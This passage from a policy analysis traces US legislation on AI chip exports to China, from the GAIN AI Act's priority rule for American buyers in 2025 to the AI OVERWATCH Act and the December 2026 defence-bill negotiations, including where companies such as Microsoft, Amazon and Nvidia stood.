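If Microsoft endorsed the bill after 31 October, the exemption is probably the best explanation for its support, with competition from Chinese cloud companies a close second. If it endorsed the September text without knowing that the exemption was coming, the exemption cannot be the reason. Microsoft would have accepted a broad new licence requirement in return for a rule that mainly hurt Chinese buyers, and Miller's explanation would be stronger. The evidence on Amazon is weaker. Andy Jassy had said in February that friendly countries would need more chips,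 which fits the exemption, but he said nothing about licences for Amazon's own shipments.

Google does not fit easily with any of these explanations. It also rents out computing power around the world, competes with Chinese cloud companies and could have applied for the exemption, yet the Journal reported that it had taken no position. The bill's benefits evidently did not make every large cloud company willing to oppose Nvidia.

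### Companies that make their own chips

Brookings noted that Microsoft, Amazon and Google depend less on Nvidia than most customers do, because each designs its own AI chips. This might make it easier for them to take a position that annoys Nvidia. A rule that cost Nvidia revenue could also help Amazon's Trainium chips compete with Nvidia's, although Amazon still needed many Nvidia chips for its customers.

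The Senate bill's certifications did not apply to chips that a company designed and made "exclusively for internal use", a phrase that the House bill lacked. It is unclear whether this covered Trainium, because Amazon keeps the chips in its own data centres but outside customers pay to run programs on them. The exemption would also have had little effect unless Amazon wanted to send the chips to China or to a Chinese company, since only those exports needed certifications. It is therefore weak evidence that the cloud companies wanted the bill to protect their own chips, and Google's silence also counts against that idea.

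### The rest of the industry

The Journal reported that Anthropic supported the bill. This was less surprising than Amazon's or Microsoft's support because, as Miller pointed out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly backed export controls for several years. Meta and Google had taken no position.

The chip industry was more united. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Letter re GAIN AI Act* (2025), sent on 5 September, argued that the rule was not needed to ensure an adequate American supply and did not seem to address a national security risk. The chipmakers' trade group also warned that foreign customers might turn to competitors if American supply looked unreliable. Smith had made much the same argument against the diffusion rule in May. The association's warning applied more strongly to the September text, which required licences for many friendly countries,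 than to the November bills, which limited their new licence requirement to countries of concern and companies based there.

| Company or group | Reported position | Source of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | For, publicly | The Journal, through Reuters |
| Amazon's cloud unit | For, in private talks with Senate staff | The Journal, through Reuters |
| Anthropic | For | The Journal, through Reuters |
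| Google and Meta | None taken | The Journal, through Reuters |
| Nvidia | Against | Its own statements |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | Against | Its letter |
| AMD, Oracle, CoreWeave and OpenAI | None given | Reuters does not mention them |

The companies in the last row were silent on the bill, which doesn't mean that they supported it or were neutral. AMD had an obvious reason to object, since the bill would have restricted its sales to China as well as Nvidia's, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). But a trade group's letter does not establish what each chipmaker thinks, and AMD's chief executive had told senators in May that some restrictions were necessary. Oracle, like Microsoft, had opposed the diffusion rule. It also runs data centres abroad, so it might have wanted the exemption, but that is a guess.

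### Start-ups and universities

The sponsors presented the bill as help for small buyers. After the October vote, Elizabeth Warren singled out "small businesses and startups" among the customers it would protect (Senate Banking Committee, *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*). In November, ExecutiveGov reported that the sponsors had again named start-ups and universities among the intended beneficiaries. Critics charge that the bill mainly favoured large companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

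The changes between September and November support the charge. Moolenaar's September filing named small businesses, start-ups and universities in its opening. Like the Senate amendment, it also required the online portal and the pooling of small orders. The November bills dropped all of this. BIS could still have created a portal when it wrote the procedures, but the law would no longer have required one. The bills also added an exemption useful only to companies with data centres abroad. The exemption had no minimum company size, but its security measures and yearly checks would have burdened a small cloud company more than Microsoft.

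The exemption was also hard to reconcile with putting Americans first, because the priority rule did not cover a cloud company's shipments to its own data centres in friendly countries. Microsoft could have sent thousands of chips to Abu Dhabi without offering them to any American buyer, even if a start-up in Texas was waiting for the same model. The requirement to keep half its computing in the United States would have limited this only for a company already near the halfway mark.

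The backlog certification is the best argument for the sponsors. One small customer's late order could block a billion-dollar sale to China, so Nvidia would have had a strong reason to fill that order quickly, which it might not otherwise have had. This would have given small customers bargaining power even if they couldn't outbid Amazon.

That power would have been greatest in a mild shortage, when Nvidia could have cleared its backlog by filling a few small orders. In a severe shortage, Microsoft's and Amazon's orders would have been late too, so Nvidia would have had to give up the Chinese sale even if it filled the small ones. It could then have decided which American customers got the chips, since the bills barred officials from choosing between them, and it would have had strong commercial reasons to serve the largest first. A start-up that rents its computing might still have benefited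 if those customers put the chips in American data centres, but it would have had to rent them from Microsoft or Amazon at whatever price they charged.

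## December 2025 to December 2026: the rule is dropped and Congress turns to outright limits

By mid-November 2025 the priority rule had passed the Senate as part of the defence bill, and two of Nvidia's biggest customers reportedly supported it. House and Senate negotiators then dropped it.

### How the rule lost

David Sacks, Donald Trump's adviser on AI, had objected to the rule since September. On 20 November Bloomberg Government reported that White House officials were urging members of Congress to reject it. The sponsors had framed the rule as "America first" partly to win over the administration. Without Trump's support, Republican negotiators had little reason to insist on keeping it in a bill that he had to sign.

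Nvidia was lobbying at the same time. On 3 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and then met privately with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, Fortune (2025) reported. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, criticised Huang that month for lobbying to kill the bill, according to the Senate Banking Committee.

Jim Banks, the bill's lead sponsor in the Senate, later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) cites only Banks for the figure. US lobbying filings show a company's total spending each quarter, not its spending on each bill, so the figure probably includes Nvidia's lobbying on other subjects.

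Congressional leaders published the final defence bill on 7 December without the priority rule. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon appears to have campaigned publicly to save it. Amazon had reportedly supported the rule only in private, so any further lobbying could easily have gone unnoticed.

### H200 sales and the January rule

The next day Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds. The shortage argument was more relevant to the H200 than to the H20, because American companies also used the H200 to train and run models.

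BIS put the policy into a regulation in January 2026. Until then, its default had been to refuse licences for such chips. It would now review applications case by case if the chip had a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The H200, with a processing performance of about 15,800 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second, qualified for this review, but Blackwell chips did not.

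The regulation also required exporters to certify that American supply was adequate. This kept part of the priority for American buyers that the White House had helped defeat in Congress a month earlier.

| | GAIN bills of November 2025 | BIS rule of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offer to American buyers first | Required | Not required |
| American supply | No backlog of US requests for the same or comparable chips | Enough of the same chip available in the United States |
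| Production | No foreseeable harm to US customers within 12 months | No diversion of factory capacity from similar or better chips for US users |
| Quantity | No limit once American buyers had what they wanted | Sales to China capped at half of US sales of the same chip, measured by processing performance |
| Who can change it | Congress | BIS |

The BIS rule gives American buyers less than the GAIN AI Act would have. Under the Act's backlog certification, a university with a late order for better chips could have blocked a sale to China. Under the BIS rule, the university has no right to buy the chips on offer, and its late order matters only if BIS thinks it shows a wider shortage. But the rule is stricter on quantity, because the GAIN bills would have allowed unlimited sales once American customers had their chips, if BIS was willing to license them.

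By late 2026 there were few sales left for the rule to cover. *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026), a report in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, says Nvidia told investors in November that it had stopped selling licensed H200s. Nvidia had made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October, but told investors to expect no further revenue there.

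### The AI OVERWATCH Act

On 30 April 2026 Banks and Warren introduced a new bill with four other senators, two from each party. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), S. 4456, dropped the right of first refusal and the chipmaker's backlog certification. It sorted data centre chips into two groups and set rules for how BIS would handle licence applications for each. The limits applied to buyers located in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or any other arms-embargoed country that the secretary of state chose to add, and to companies based in those countries.

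| | Restricted chips | Other covered chips |
|---|---|---|
| Main tests | Processing performance of 21,000 or more, or a lower limit for chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 | Roughly the thresholds in the GAIN bills |
| Examples | Blackwell | H200 and H20 |
| Licences | BIS must refuse them all | BIS must refuse them all for a time, then may approve them after notifying Congress |

The lower limit for new chips would make it hard for Nvidia to design another chip for China. It would bar a new model with a processing performance of 4,800, but not the H200, which has three times that performance. But because the limit is based only on computing power and density, not memory speed, a new chip with exactly the H20's specifications would still fall just outside the restricted group.

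For the other covered chips, the bill would cancel every existing licence on the day it became law. Until two weeks after the commerce secretary sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", BIS would have to refuse each new application within one business day. Among other things, the strategy would have to assess whether China would scale back its own chip programme if it could buy American chips, which Nvidia and its critics have argued about for years. The bill set no deadline for the strategy, so an administration could shorten or prolong the freeze by choosing when to submit it.

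After the freeze, BIS would have to send each licence it proposed to grant to two congressional committees and wait at least 30 days. The wait would be 60 days for proposals sent between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress is often away. Each proposal would have to certify that the sale would not reduce the availability of chips, including parts such as high-bandwidth memory, for Americans. This was what remained of the GAIN AI Act's supply test, but the government rather than the chipmaker would be responsible for it. Each proposal would also have to certify that the buyer would not help a foreign military and that the sale would not reduce the American lead in installed computing power.

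The April text gave Congress time to object but no special procedure for blocking a licence. A House bill of the same name let Congress stop a sale by passing a joint resolution, as it can with arms exports, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. Faisal reports that the version now heading for the defence bill gives Congress 30 days to block licences, which suggests that the negotiators adopted something like the House procedure. But a president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. The 30 days would therefore be more useful for publicity and pressure than for stopping a sale that the president was determined to allow.

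The April version of the ban on the best chips had no end date, though BIS could eventually revise the thresholds. Al-Eqtisadiah and Faisal both describe the December version as banning chips as advanced as Blackwell for at least 18 months.

### A ban and a queue

The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. If Nvidia had filled its American orders, it could have applied for a licence to sell China any chip, including Blackwell. Under a ban, BIS has to refuse a Blackwell licence even if Nvidia has unsold chips that no American buyer wants.

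In a severe shortage, a rule that American buyers come first has much the same effect as a ban on sales to China. If the GAIN AI Act had been law in the tight market of August 2026, Nvidia would probably have struggled to certify that nobody in the United States was waiting for chips, and most sales to China would have stopped without a ban.

The priority rule and a ban differ more in the arguments they depend on. The case for the priority rule was weak if American companies were short of electricity rather than chips, as Microsoft's and Amazon's executives suggested in October 2025. The case for a ban does not depend on a shortage, because its supporters argue that China's military and AI companies should not have the chips at all. Nvidia's assurances about supply do not address that argument. But the main commercial objection, that Chinese buyers will turn to Huawei and stay there, applies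 more strongly to a ban, which keeps the market closed however many chips Nvidia can make.

American buyers gain something from either approach, since both free up memory and packaging. But the ban gives them no notice of sales, no right to buy and no bargaining power over a late order. Nvidia would decide who got the extra supply and could sell it to customers in Europe or the Gulf as easily as to a start-up in Texas.

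### Cloud companies' own shipments and customers

The April bill kept the trusted US person exemption for companies' shipments to their own data centres abroad. It also fixed the apparent drafting mistake in the Senate's GAIN bill by waiving the main licence requirement for AI chips. The exemption covered restricted chips too, so Microsoft could have used it to send Blackwell chips to Abu Dhabi.

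The bill kept the limits on foreign ownership and on computing abroad, and added requirements that an approved company check who its customers were and that its security standards cover remote access. BIS would have 90 days to write the regulations. It would also have to consider extending the exemption to certain allied countries, but the Emirates were not on the bill's list of allies, so Microsoft's partner G42 would not have benefited.

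The exemption may still be in the version intended for the defence bill. Al-Eqtisadiah's sources said the negotiators had made only slight changes to the chip bills, but Faisal's account of the deal does not mention the exemption.

The negotiators' version also limits remote access, which the April text did not do for companies outside the exemption. Export controls mostly deal with where a chip goes, so a Chinese AI company can rent Blackwell chips in a Malaysian data centre and train a model on them without importing anything. A clause backed by Dave McCormick, a Republican senator, is meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips this way. In November 2026 the Commerce Department took a first step towards the same goal, with a rule aimed at Chinese companies' access to clusters large enough to train advanced models.

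Limits on remote access would affect cloud companies more directly than the GAIN AI Act would have, because renting out chips is their business. They might lose Chinese customers and would probably have to do more to find out who was behind each account. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his opening statement, Scott did not say who owned the data centres.

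It is unclear where Microsoft, Amazon and Google stand on these limits or on the bill as a whole, and Faisal gives no position for them or their trade associations. Their behaviour in 2025 is a poor guide because the GAIN AI Act would have restricted what Nvidia could sell, while the remote-access clause restricts what the cloud companies themselves can sell. They have reason to support the bill for its exemption and to oppose it for the remote-access clause, and their position may depend on how many Chinese customers they have.

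### The defence bill in December 2026

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put the AI OVERWATCH Act and two related bills into the next defence bill. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

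The tracking bill also affects cloud companies, since they ship chips to data centres abroad. Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking technology was untested and might not work. On 30 November, however, Nvidia said it would require foreign "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, to run its tracking software.

Nvidia tried to repeat its 2025 success. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that by late September the two companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. Senate Democrats were pressing Trump in the opposite direction. Warren, Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim held a news conference about his meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping, that month, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

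The sponsors got the last approval they needed on 3 December, when Scott agreed to add the three bills to the defence package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, called it the first time Scott had signalled support for the measures. House and Senate leaders had already accepted the bills before the package came out, whereas the priority rule had only the Senate's backing at the same stage in 2025.

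Scott then opened a hearing on export controls with Huang as the witness. "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut", Scott said. Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He also said that the most advanced chips should go to American companies, which sounded to Banks like the GAIN AI Act, the bill Nvidia had fought a year earlier. "You're saying you're for it?" Banks asked, reminding Huang that he had called the bill harmful to the United States. Huang replied that he did not remember saying so and did not know the details of the bill. He had endorsed a principle without committing Nvidia to support either the old priority rule or the new ban.

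Trump's position is harder to predict. He has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips or Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin line, so he may not object much to the ban itself. He is more likely to object to the bill's treatment of older chips, because his administration allowed H200 sales and the bill would let Congress review them. In November his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said no further limits on older Nvidia chips were necessary, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

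The White House often asks for final changes at this stage of a defence bill, and the negotiators had not published the text by 4 December. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that the president might have to bargain. If he refused, he would have to veto the whole bill to stop the chip measures. He vetoed a defence bill in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him.
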